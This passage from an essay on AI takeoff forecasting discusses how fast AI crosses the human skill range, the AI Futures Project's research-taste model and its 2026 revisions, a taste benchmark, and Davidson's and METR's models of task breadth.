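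The reply also gave a rough estimate of how much compute separates the bottom of the human range from the top. The writer guessed that most people could reach a few amateur dan in Go if they trained hard, which puts an unusually weak trained player about ten handicap stones below the best. He thought that doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's was worth about one stone, so gaining ten stones would take a network about 1,000 times larger. That is three orders of magnitude in model size, or six in compute if the amount of training rises in step. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, crossing the range takes 2.5 to 5 years, while at the old hardware rate of 0.15 it takes 20 to 40. A project with thousands of times more compute than its predecessors can cross the whole range at once.

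This explains Go well, and probably StarCraft too. I see three independent weaknesses in using it as reassurance about general-purpose AI.

Developers can move effort between skills even when their total spending hardly grows. OpenAI did this with programming, and developers could do it with another skill next year. A limit on total spending therefore limits how fast AI improves on average, but AI could still cross the human range very quickly in any particular skill.

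A new method could also use computers that already exist. Kokotajlo suspects that if the decisive methods arrive late, progress will be extremely fast, because so much compute will have accumulated by then. One forum writer expects that a new, more brain-like kind of AI would need at most about 30 person-years of research to go from first looking impressive to being far better than people at nearly everything. Another replied that a weaker version would come first, that developers would combine it with language models, and that even if extra compute improved a system as steeply as it improved AlphaZero, the system would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. Who is right depends largely on how much compute the first version needs. A company that first gets the method working on a thousandth of its computers can scale it up a thousandfold within weeks,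 while one that already needs all of them has to wait for new data centres.

AI can also do research itself, which adds research labour without hiring more people. In most of METR's simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. If anything like that happens, research effort will rise suddenly while general-purpose AI is in the upper part of the human range for research.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

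The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario AI 2027, uses the width of the human range directly in its forecasts. In its model, AI first automates coding and then catches up on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each of her experiments is worth 3.7 times as much. Every SD multiplies taste by the same factor. For someone $z$ SDs above the median,

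$$\text{taste} = 3.7^{\,z/3.1}$$

which gives 1.5 for one SD and 2.3 for two.

In the model, an AI's $z$ rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and the slope of that line is called the taste slope. The AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after those replacements. An AI at the median replaces half of the staff but raises the average by only about 12%, while one at the 99.9th percentile multiplies it by about 3.4. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes in the upper part of the range, and how soon it comes depends on the slope.

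The project also uses the human range to define superhuman ability. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is ahead of a company's best researcher by twice as many SDs as the best is ahead of the median. If the best is 3.1 SDs above the median, this AI is 9.3 SDs above it and has about 50 times the median researcher's taste. Nobody knows whether research ideas that much better exist.

The slope is based on historical data about how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various metrics. The forecast therefore has the same problems as those data, including a lack of novices and tests with low ceilings. It also assumes that research taste follows the same pattern as skills that have been scored, though taste offers few exact rewards for training.

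A survey of 12 people supports a different part of the model, the assumption that each SD raises taste by the same factor. Their answers implied that taste rises about as steeply per SD between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two rates was 1.01 if the top means the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if it means the best of 100. The project advises great caution about this result. The answers also concern how much human researchers differ, so they are not evidence of how fast AI gains on them.

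The model's published numbers make it possible to compare its slope with Greenblatt's. Once AI does all the research, and if only its taste improves, each doubling of its speed-up of research takes

$$2^{\,\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. Here $\beta$ measures how much harder further progress becomes, and $m$ is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median values were 0.315 and 0.248, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Since one SD is worth 0.61 doublings of taste, an $m$ of 0.248 corresponds to 0.41 SDs per doubling of effective compute, or about 1.35 SDs per tenfold.

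That is close to Greenblatt's 1.2, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on how AI has moved through the human range so far and Lifland commented on Greenblatt's draft. At 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase and 1.2 tenfold increases a year, AI would go from the median researcher's taste to the 99.9th percentile in a little under two years.

### The revisions of 2026

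In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts of automated coding earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who now thought AI could automate coding once it succeeded at 80% of tasks that take a person one year, rather than three years.

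In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) updated the estimates for research taste to take account of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste, on tasks whose answers P-Zero can verify. Lifland raised both his slope and his estimate of how far the top researcher is ahead of the median. Halstead, who was giving estimates for the first time, chose even higher values, and Kokotajlo left his unchanged.

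The update doesn't give units for the slope, but ratios between slopes are enough to see what the changes do. The last column below uses Lifland's $\beta$ from December for everyone and assumes that his $m$ of 0.248 came from the first row's values:

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste, median = 1 | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.20 |
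| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

If the slope is above 1, improvements in taste alone eventually slow down, and if it is below 1, they speed up until something else stops them. The forecasters' slopes differ by less than a third but fall on opposite sides of 1. Estimates of the slope from historical records aren't precise enough to show which outcome to expect.

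Other evidence on taste is less favourable to AI than P-Zero's. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model picks the AI safety research proposal that experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that such researchers would pick correctly 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, managed 60%, about a third of the way from guessing to the experts. With 92 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Both results could be right, because P-Zero's tasks have answers that can be checked, and one would expect a trained model to do best on such tasks. The shadow evaluations, in which agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within hours, fit the lower estimate better.

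Lifland and colleagues also added a way to forecast automated coding from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up at 2x, expects the amount above 1x to double every five months, and thinks 20x corresponds to full automation. That amount would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028. All the project's current forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown or a voluntary pause would make them too early.

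### Breadth across tasks

According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecast, divides AI research and development into many tasks and estimates the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of them and automating 100%. This gap is easy to confuse with the width of the human range, but the two are different. The model originally predicted human-level general AI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

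Davidson's gap measures how widely tasks differ in difficulty for AI. If AI reached novice level on a new one of ten tasks each year and took six months to pass the best human at it, every crossing would be quick, but eight years would separate the second task from the tenth. If AI instead started on all ten at once and took ten years over each, every crossing would be slow, but the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks would be zero because AI would finish them all together. Crossing times for chess or virology are therefore not estimates of the gap in Davidson's model.

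METR's simpler model also works with breadth, and leaves out research taste altogether. The share of research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{\text{half}}/E)^{v}}$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, $E_{\text{half}}$ is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ is how quickly AI becomes able to do the rest as compute grows. Kwa puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, based partly on asking other people. The share never reaches 100%, but going from 20% to 99% takes 3.9 tenfold increases in effective compute at the low end of his range and 10.9 at the high end. At 1.1 tenfold increases a year, that takes between 3.5 and almost 10 years, before counting any acceleration from AI's own research. With that acceleration, his median date for 99% is in 2032.
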